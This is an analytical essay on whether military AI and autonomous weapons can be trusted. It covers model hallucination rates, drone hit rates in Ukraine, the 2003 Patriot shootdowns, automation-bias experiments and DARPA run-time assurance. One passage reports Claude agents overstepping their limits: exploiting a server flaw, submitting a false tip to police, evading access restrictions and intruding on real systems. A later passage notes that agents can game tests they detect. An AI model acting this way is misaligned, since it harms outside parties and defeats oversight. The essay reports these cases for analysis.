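A language model generates text that is likely to follow from what came before, and an invented map reference can be as plausible as a real one. The way developers grade models can encourage invention. If a test gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or no answer, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, argues that such grading gives models, and the companies that train them, an incentive to attempt every question. The net score on its AA-Omniscience test counts a wrong answer as heavily as a right one, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right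 than wrong. Targeting can require far more certainty, such as the 98 percent threshold in the earlier example of acting on an alarm. A model could therefore do well on the firm's test and still answer much too readily for targeting.

Models have improved quickly on this test. In November 2025 all but three were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly. By late 2026 the most accurate, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79 percent correctly, according to Artificial Analysis. Models still differ widely in how often they guess. The firm's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guessed instead of declining, among the questions it could not answer correctly. The lowest rate was 4 percent, for two of Google's Gemini 4 models. In its autumn announcements, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, the firm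 reported rates of 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort. The rate also varies with a model's settings. For Gemini 4 Carbon it was 4 percent at medium effort and 11 percent at high effort.

A more knowledgeable model can therefore be less trustworthy. If a model answers 79 percent of questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 59 percent of the rest and declines to answer the others, about 14 percent of the answers it gives are wrong. If a second model answers only 60 percent correctly but guesses wrongly on 4 percent of the rest, less than 3 percent of its answers are wrong. An intelligence officer who can look elsewhere for missing facts might well prefer the second model.

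Developers' own figures can look very different. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that in September 2026 OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2 percent within hours. OpenAI described its changes as fixes to give the best estimate of the available model's performance. Neither figure can be compared with the 59 percent for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, because the tests and definitions differ.

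These percentages don't measure error rates in military work. AA-Omniscience tests a model's own knowledge, whereas military staff would usually give a model reports to search. That should reduce made-up answers, but battlefield reports have gaps, and a model that tends to guess will do the most damage when the reports don't contain the answer. Small error rates also add up, as small doubts do in an assurance case. If a plan relies on 20 independent facts, each 99 percent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is about 82 percent.

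Agents can also go beyond their assigned task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction on data behind a token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool. The form was a false tip to Philadelphia police about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions evidently did not rule out tasks with consequences for real people, so this goal was also incomplete.

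Anthropic called the real-world impact of these cases minimal. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs. Without those figures, nobody can calculate a rate. A rate is available for a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (about 21 percent), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

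That rate does not predict how often a military planning agent would exceed its orders, because the institute gave the model a hacking task and internet access and tested it without the usual cyber safeguards. A closed military network would also keep an agent away from public websites, but it would not stop the agent from working around restrictions inside the network, where the data and tools may be much more sensitive.

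An agent can also act on wrong information about where it is running. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A wider search of about 481 million found no others as serious. Armed forces could make a similar mistake if they moved planning software from an exercise network to a live one without updating its instructions.

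### What is known about AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Most hit rates from Ukraine come from manufacturers or one of the two armies, and many omit the number of flights. An unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that the hit rate of manually flown drones had fallen to 30 to 50 percent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. A think-tank report that Breaking Defense covered in March 2025 credited AI guidance with a "three- or four-fold" improvement, but from a baseline of about 10 percent. The two figures for drones without AI guidance probably reflect different pilots, targets or definitions of a hit.

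Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, has said AI is used virtually everywhere but "can make mistakes". DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) put Ukraine's losses to jamming and other causes at roughly 10,000 drones a month. That total includes drones with and without AI, so it does not give a failure rate for either.

The HX-2, a strike drone from the German company Helsing, has a fuller record than most. The figures below come from Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*, Militarnyi's *WELT* and razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*.

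| Setting | Result | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Military trials in Germany, the UK and Kenya | Hit rates at or very close to 100 percent | Helsing, in Defence Industry Europe |
| Front-line tests in Ukraine | 25 percent of drones could launch | Bloomberg, in Militarnyi |
| Use in Ukraine | 5 hits in 14 cases | A Ukrainian document that WELT obtained, in Militarnyi |
| Later exercise in Lithuania | 15 of 17 targets hit | razomua.media |

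The gap between 5 hits in 14 and 15 in 17 is unlikely to be due to chance. If the drone had the same hit rate in both settings, a gap this large would occur less than 1 percent of the time. But the samples are too small to support much more than that. Five hits in 14 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 13 to 65 percent. Helsing says it has substantially modernised the drone, so the Lithuanian result may reflect a better version, an easier setting or both.

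Much of the trouble had little to do with target recognition. WELT's investigation attributed the problems to unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets and awkward touch controls, and found that Russian air defences played a small part. RBC-Ukraine reported that jamming near the front repeatedly cut the drones' link to their operators. According to a German defence ministry presentation described in Espreso's *Ukraine suspends orders for Helsing's AI drones following battlefield test setbacks* (2026), the drones also lacked some of the AI features Helsing had promised.

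Helsing (2026) disputed the criticism, saying that Ukraine had approved the HX-2 for front-line use and that the unit that tested it had asked for over 1,000 more. The German ministry said its management had not reviewed or approved the presentation, according to Kyiv Post. Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* that demand among Ukrainian units was growing by October 2026. Höller (2026) reported in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* that two German attack drone variants passed live-fire trials in November, a step towards first deliveries by the end of the year. Passing these trials is useful evidence, but the HX-2 already had a near-perfect trial record, by its maker's account, when it ran into problems at the front.

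The most serious documented failure killed three civilians on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators sent the drone towards the station and that its software was then supposed to choose the final target. The software could reportedly recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching them.

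Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that investigators think the drone was autonomous because it had a camera and a small Nvidia computer but no antenna for an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in its group was transmitting. This evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, although reporters photographed similar computers in two other wrecks. The navigation error alone does not explain the deaths, because people had chosen a petrol station as the destination, and a drone that reached the propane tanks might have killed more.

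### Why war is a harder test than driving

In war, an opponent looks for the conditions in which a system fails and then tries to create them. A self-driving car has to cope with rain, roadworks and careless drivers, but these are not deliberate attempts to make it fail.

Suppose a drone fails in 2 percent of attacks in clear air, 10 percent in smoke and 90 percent against one unusual background. In trials, these conditions make up 90, 9 and 1 percent of flights, so the drone fails 3.6 percent of the time overall. If the enemy discovers the weakness and reproduces that background in half of all attacks, the failure rate rises to about 47 percent, even though the drone has not changed and the trials were accurate when the testers ran them.

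Captured equipment speeds up this search. Some of the Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and stayed largely intact. The computer in the drone that killed the three civilians had no encryption, according to Ukrainian officials, so experts could view its stored terrain images and the code showing which kinds of object it would attack. Defenders can use that information to work out what to hide and what to imitate.

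The side that launched the drone often learns less from the same flight. A car company can usually recover a vehicle's data after a crash, whereas an attack drone destroys itself or comes down in enemy territory, and jamming may already have cut off the video. Crews also avoid some of the hardest conditions. DW followed an HX-2 crew that chose its day by wind, rain and cloud cover, which makes sense for the mission but provides little evidence of how the drone performs in bad weather. Helsing told DW that the drone had not yet flown enough at the front for a fundamental assessment, and that the company was still adapting the design to constantly changing enemy jamming.

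## Does a human supervisor make an unreliable system safe?

Armed forces often respond to doubts about a machine's reliability by having a person supervise it, either approving each attack beforehand or watching and stopping it if necessary. In theory, this works well. If software picks the wrong target in 10 percent of its recommendations and a reviewer catches 90 percent of those mistakes, only 1 percent of the recommendations lead to a wrong attack.

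If the person looks away or the radio link drops, a weapon that needs approval holds fire, whereas a weapon that only allows a veto continues the attack. In both cases the 90 percent figure is an assumption about the reviewer, whose performance depends on working conditions as much as on skill.

### What a supervisor needs

Reviewers need enough time to examine a target and act on any doubts before the attack becomes irreversible. They also need information that the software did not use. Suppose half the software's mistakes come from a fault in the image, such as smoke, and the reviewer sees only that image. A reviewer who misses all of those mistakes and catches 90 percent of the others will catch only 45 percent of all the mistakes. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a worse case, in which the software shows a single "best" target and filters out the alternatives before anyone sees them.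 The commander can approve or refuse that target but cannot compare it with another.

Reviewers must also understand where the system tends to go wrong, which gets harder as it improves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research, which found that people made more errors from misplaced trust in automation when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose better software cuts wrong recommendations from 10 percent to 2 percent, but the reviewer relaxes and catches 40 percent of them instead of 90. Wrong attacks then rise from 1 to 1.2 percent of recommendations.

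The supervisor's authority to refuse also matters. A lieutenant who has to justify every rejection to a colonel, but never an approval, will soon learn to approve the system's recommendations.

Finally, the workload has to be manageable. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven software, needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had over 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Software may do much of that work better, but a team of 20 has far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

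### How speed erodes review

In a simplified example, a human reviews recommendations from software, one in ten of which is wrong. A full check takes six minutes and catches 90 percent of the wrong recommendations, while a glance takes 20 seconds and catches 10 percent. The reviewer cannot tell in advance which recommendations deserve a full check. If n recommendations arrive in an hour, with n between 10 and 180, the reviewer has time to check (180 − n)/17 of them fully and must glance at the rest.

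| Recommendations per hour | Average time for each | Share of errors caught | Wrong recommendations approved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | 90 percent | 0.1 |
| 30 | 2 minutes | 34 percent | 2.0 |
| 60 | 1 minute | 19 percent | 4.8 |
| 180 | 20 seconds | 10 percent | 16.2 |

From the first row to the last, the number of recommendations rises 18-fold and the number of wrong approvals rises 162-fold. A commander could restore the 90 percent catch rate by assigning 18 reviewers, or by letting recommendations lapse if nobody has time to check them. Either choice gives up some of the speed or savings that made the software attractive.

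### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, the US Army system that missed a Scud at Dhahran in 1991, shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. Its main task in that war was to stop ballistic missiles, but a battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's computers classified each object on radar and displayed the result to the crew as an icon on a screen.

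The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shootdown, which happened shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March as two Royal Air Force Tornados returned to Kuwait. As the second Tornado descended towards Ali Al Salem air base, its flight profile matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered many types of missile from around the world, not just those Iraq might have.

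The Patriot crew's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an electronic "friend or foe" query and received no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave its crew no warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query that all coalition aircraft used. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado.

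The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They had no view of the wider air picture. The inquiry listed this "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, using the word to mean that the battery was working largely alone, not that the weapon fired itself. The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

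US Central Command investigators similarly found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing rules and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

On 2 April, two Patriot batteries mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and shot it down, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as he flew back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, although the public summary of the investigation did not say how. Soldiers had followed the rules when they shot down the Tornado, so better discipline alone would not have prevented both accidents.

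In another incident, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery and disabled it, but no soldiers were hurt. A former official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* thought the pilot might have mistaken the battery's radar for an Iraqi one.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic". The Army had trained operators to trust the software, as a heavy missile attack would require. But in 30 days they faced only nine ballistic missiles, among some 41,000 coalition flights. If the classifier misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, operators would see about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

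The Army already had evidence of the problem. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, found that earlier trials had shown Patriot misclassifying objects. Developers never fully fixed this, and operator training did not include the warnings. The Army's inquiry criticised training that relied on "rote drills" and judged the system too lethal for crews with so little preparation. According to an Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft after 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles.

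Hawley cautions against blaming the operators, who mostly did what the Army had taught them. As Patriot became more automated, their job changed from running the system to supervising it, but their training and procedures did not change to match. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but they had no good reason to doubt the label on their screen and no independent way to check it.

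### Do people trust machines too much?

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting advice that deserves trust. The Patriot cases suggest automation bias, but accidents cannot show how common it is, because nobody investigates the engagements in which a crew correctly overruled the computer.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft in seven or ten seconds each. In most rounds they then received advice. The researchers attributed it at random to an AI or a human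 analyst, described that source as well tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong. Participants could keep or change their answer.

People with the least knowledge of and exposure to AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with somewhat more experience, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as evidence that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

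Switching was sometimes the right choice, though, since about half the advice was correct. Participants also had good reason to take advice, because they had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would give 2.5.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier study. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the trials analysed, compared with 9 percent for the other group. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the other group about 18 percent, as estimated from the paper's statistical model. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice answers right against 52 percent, but they were still less likely to follow wrong advice after the researchers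 adjusted for this.

Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, according to the paper. This probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include trials in which people kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it.

Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people identified enemies and civilians in a simulated drone mission. They saw each image for less than a second, and a robot then gave them advice that was secretly random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time. Their accuracy in those cases fell to 54 percent, compared with 72 percent for first answers overall.

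In contrast, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, found that AI labels made no significant difference to the decisions of 81 Australian officer cadets. The cadets watched video of a person approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot. They did about equally well with correct labels, incorrect labels or none. The researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong. A sample of 81 could also miss a modest effect.

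The largest military experiment, reported in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of an AI targeting system. It found strong aversion to AI advice, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), a co-author, adds in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, though more detailed information removed the difference.

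These results are more consistent than they first appear. People relied on the machine when they had barely seen the target and could not check the answer, and on their own judgment when they had a clear view and a warning that the labels might be wrong. Reviewers who are reluctant to approve an AI's recommendations are not necessarily good at spotting the wrong ones. A reviewer who rejects one in ten at random will catch only about one error in ten. None of these experiments tested people who had already made many decisions on a night shift, when automation bias may matter most.

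### Review times in Gaza

The best-known claims about hurried review concern Lavender, Israeli software that rated people in Gaza by level of suspicion. CIGI's *AI at War* summarises an investigation by the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. They reported that early in the war Lavender identified about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that people often approved its choices in under 20 seconds despite a reported error rate of 10 percent.

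The Israeli military disputes this account. In an April 2024 statement, it denied using AI to identify militants, described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. According to an article in JUSTICE, the military's principle is that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. In an article published by a West Point research centre and quoted by AFCEA, Mimran similarly defends Gospel, Israel's other well-known targeting system, as a tool whose recommendations commanders may disregard. The right to disregard recommendations shows that reviewers had authority, but not that they had the time or independent information to assess them.

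Outside researchers also disagree about the 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably incorrect. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute the results to the confidence levels Israeli commanders chose to accept. This would shift responsibility from hurried reviewers to the people who set the rules, but it would not make the targets any more accurate.

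The dispute is partly about what the 20 seconds measured. They may have been the whole review, which would have left no time to verify anything, or only the final signature after hours of work by analysts, in which case they are weak evidence of the review's quality. Israel has not published records that would settle this. If the reported figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked.

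The lack of time may have been avoidable. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Reviewing them for six minutes each takes 3,700 hours, which roughly 90 people could complete in a 40-hour week. Checking a name against fresh intelligence could take much longer, but the time available for each name still depends on how many reviewers a force assigns and how many targets it demands.

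Careful review would not resolve every concern about the number of targets. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI that could find 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Even if every target were lawful, an armed force that once could not find them all could now attack far more of them, and a reviewer who judges targets one at a time does not control the total destruction.

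### Two standards for human involvement

The US standard, set by Pentagon policy, is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Senate has tried to define. Many governments and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control". Neither phrase has an agreed definition, but supporters of meaningful human control generally want a person to understand the weapon and the situation well enough to decide on an attack, and to be able to prevent it.

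The best argument for the US wording is that the most important decisions may come long before an attack. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes military doctrine as relying on testing, training and robust design instead of direct human control over every use of lethal force. The Tornado case supports this emphasis, because the broad criteria, missing codes and narrow training were all in place before the aircraft appeared on the radar. That battery would have met a standard that required only that a person make the final decision. The flexible wording also allows a ship's defences to fire at missiles that arrive too fast for the crew to approve each shot.

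Supporters of meaningful human control can reply that people testing a drone can't know months earlier that a bus will stop beside its target. Someone has to judge the attack in the circumstances that arise, and answer for it afterwards. A standard that varies with the weapon and the situation also gives officials little basis for rejecting anything. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, argues in Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control* that the whole purpose of these systems is to take people further out of the loop. If so, a vague standard will probably weaken under pressure for speed.

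The US standard also leaves out software that only recommends targets. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such software has received little scrutiny because policymakers wrongly assume it preserves human judgment.

Meaningful human control is the better standard for a planned strike on a town, where waiting is usually possible and a mistake can kill many civilians. The US wording is better suited to defence against incoming missiles. Under either standard, a force could test its reviewers by slipping known errors into their work during exercises. If the reviewers caught 29 realistic, independent errors in a row, testers could be 95 percent confident that they catch more than 90 percent of such errors. The exercise would have to run at the pace of real operations, since reviewers might do much worse when they are busier.

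### When a human veto costs lives

Human review can also cause deaths by delaying a defence. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot batteries in 2003 engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, and none caused damage or deaths. The Scud that got through at Dhahran in 1991 killed 28 US soldiers. If slower procedures in 2003 had saved both aircraft but let one such missile hit a barracks, far more people could have died than the three who would have been saved. Keith Dear of the technology company Fujitsu told Computer Weekly that insisting on someone in the loop is "a choice to lose" as warfare speeds up.

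People can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

These cases justify automatic fire only where an attack leaves no time for review and few friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby. One compromise would be to let Patriot engage ballistic missiles automatically but require a second source of information before it fires at anything that might be an aircraft. Even this might not have saved Lieutenant White, because the computer had classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

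Several of the changes recommended after 2003 would give crews fewer false alarms and better information without making them wait longer to fire at a real missile. The Defense Science Board wanted more operator control, but it also called for a repaired "friend or foe" system, better links between air-defence units and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British inquiry wanted tighter criteria for classifying missiles, and the head of RAF Strike Command also recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

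## How do defence research agencies try to make autonomy dependable?

A supervisor can catch only some of a machine's mistakes, so research agencies also try to make the machine fail less often and to keep its remaining failures from doing harm.

### DARPA's task

The US government created DARPA in 1958 in response to Sputnik, a Soviet satellite heavy enough to suggest that the Soviets might also put a nuclear weapon in orbit. DARPA's job is to prevent such surprises and to create them for adversaries. In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of its Information Innovation Office, estimated that about 70 percent of DARPA's programmes used AI, machine learning or autonomy. In a talk published as CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), Turek said the office's goal was AI "that we can bet our lives on". The Department of Defense's *DARPA Aims to Develop AI, Autonomy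 Applications Warfighters Can Trust* (2024) singled out software that makes life-or-death recommendations.

Turek did not expect companies to do this work unprompted. A company can start with tasks where errors do little harm, such as summarising documents, but an adversary may force the military to use AI for tasks in which mistakes kill people. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a research agenda published in June, makes the same case. It calls for work on understanding AI systems, controlling them and defending them against attack, and argues that private industry neglects the military side of these problems because work on it has no immediate commercial payoff. Eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies helped choose the problems at a workshop in January 2026.

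According to the agenda, results from today's benchmarks for AI agents "do not credibly predict real-world performance", and capable agents can game a test once they detect that they are being tested. Two years earlier, Turek had named better evaluation as one of the field's most important problems.

DARPA can afford projects that fail. Suppose it funds ten projects at $20 million each and nine produce nothing useful. If the tenth is worth $1 billion to the armed forces, the $200 million was well spent. DARPA knows its maximum loss before the projects start, and others can avoid repeating a failure if it is well documented.

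A defence research agency cannot accept unmeasured risks in the systems it develops, because other people bear the loss. If testers find that a drone attacks the wrong object 10 percent of the time in snow, a commander can keep it out of snow. If nobody has measured this, the commander doesn't know that a limit is needed. A research project can therefore succeed even if its drone performs badly in snow, as long as the researchers record the problem and tell commanders about it.

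### How run-time assurance works

In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted at the student to recover. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicted the crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

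Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use this rescue to introduce run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor takes over from a complex controller that is about to break a safety limit. The complex controller here was a human pilot, but it could also be a neural network that nobody can fully verify. A typical system repeats these steps many times a second:

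1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as a hard left turn.
2. The monitor reads the aircraft's position, speed and attitude. It predicts whether a simple fallback manoeuvre could still keep the aircraft within its limits after that command.
3. If the fallback would still work, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If it would not, the fallback takes over immediately. A ground vehicle might brake to a halt, and an aeroplane might fly in a circle.
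5. The complex controller gets control back once the danger has passed. Some designs return it at once and others wait for a set condition.

The monitor has to look ahead because a machine can be bound to break a limit before it has done so. Imagine a drone flying at speed v towards the edge of a village that it must not enter. It can slow down by a metres per second every second, and its fallback takes t seconds to respond. The drone can still stop in time only if its distance d from the edge satisfies

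d > vt + v² / (2a)

A drone flying at 30 metres per second that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 5 metres per second squared travels 15 metres before it starts braking and another 90 metres before it stops. If it is 100 metres from the edge, it has not yet broken a rule but can no longer stop in time. At 10 metres per second it needs only 15 metres to stop, so the monitor can let it fly much closer. A fixed boundary at 105 metres would be just as safe at these speeds, but it would keep a slow drone out of airspace it could use.

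There is seldom such a simple formula for an aeroplane, but the monitor can instead simulate the fallback from the aircraft's current state and check that the whole predicted path stays within limits. The path must also end somewhere the aircraft can stay safely, such as a holding circle, because otherwise the fallback may only delay an accident.

The monitor's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on how the complex controller works. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification each time they change that controller. This eases the problem that every software update weakens the old test evidence. The monitor also offers an alternative to impossible amounts of testing. Civil aviation requires the worst failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing that by trials alone would take roughly three billion hours without a failure,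 or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

Run-time assurance works only for limits that somebody can define and the machine can measure, such as altitude or distance from a village. It cannot enforce "attack only tanks", because the monitor would need its own reliable way of recognising a tank, which is the problem that made the complex controller hard to verify. The tank-hunting drone's assurance case relied on crews to keep it out of towns. Run-time assurance could enforce that rule in software, but it could not stop the drone from attacking a tractor in a field that it had mistaken for a tank.

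Even a simple limit depends on accurate measurements. If an enemy shifts the drone's satellite position reading by 200 metres, the village boundary shifts by the same distance. A weapon may also have no safe fallback. A drone one second from impact has little room to turn away, and an interceptor that breaks off may let a missile reach the ship. Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance is sometimes inappropriate and that developers who use it still need some confidence in the complex controller.

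### The X-62A flights

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which began in 2019, put AI in control of a real fighter. Before that, in August 2020, its AI agents competed in simulated F-16s, and the winner beat an experienced pilot in all five rounds. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the winning AI had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe, so the score is weak evidence of how it would have fought in a real aircraft.

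The programme then moved to the X-62A, also called VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first flights, in December 2022. AI agents from four organisations flew the aircraft against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. The team skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft, saving a year or more. It found no major problems, but some differences between the live flights and the simulations.

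The aircraft already had a form of run-time assurance, which the engineers left unchanged. The Air Current describes "safety trips", dating from the late 1990s, that monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft nears one of them, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Air Force Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said every test was no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight. The team could fly an AI it did not yet trust because the safety case relied on the old monitor and the pilot.

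The team made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In the final month the X-62A fought mock dogfights with an F-16 flown by a human, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and ended with nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second.

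Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that safety pilots never used their switch to disconnect the AI during the dogfights. Kohler does not say how often the automatic trips activated, which would be a better measure of how the AI behaved near its limits.

Officials have not released the score of the dogfights, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, did say in December 2023 that in DARPA's work on crewed against uncrewed combat the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He did not specify whether he meant the flights, the simulations or both, and the last part of his remark suggests that the rules affected the result.

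A published score would still not show whether the AI was reliable. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that engineers sometimes uploaded new software while the aircraft was in the air. No single version flew enough to establish a reliability record. Even if all 21 flights were treated as independent, failure-free trials of one system, they would rule out only failure rates above about 13 percent per flight.

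The flights also left out much of what makes combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that VISTA does not include real-world sensors, contested environments or non-cooperative adversaries. A dogfight against a known opponent does not test whether the AI can find an enemy or tell one from an airliner. Turek thought air combat was a comparatively simple place to start, because a child is unlikely to run out in front of an aircraft and physics limits what the aircraft can do.

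The programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, told reporters that its purpose was to show that the team could test AI agents safely in air combat, and the flights are good evidence that it could. They did not establish how such agents could enter service. James Valpiani, who led the test pilot school, said in April 2024 that there was no way to certify an aircraft under machine-learning control.

In September 2024 the same aircraft tested a smoother kind of run-time assurance in a separate project. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, mixed the pilot's command with the fallback's instead of switching abruptly from one to the other:

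command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command

The value of λ is 0 when the aircraft is well inside its limits and rises towards 1 as the aircraft nears a limit. Over five flights, test pilots tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, the load that a manoeuvre puts on the aircraft and crew. The system passed all 14 test points, and the aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits.

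The g-force briefly exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. Singletary and colleagues trace this to their simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. Their safety proof applied to the model, and the real aircraft behaved slightly differently. A margin would solve this problem, but engineers need to know roughly how wrong the model is to choose a sensible one. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

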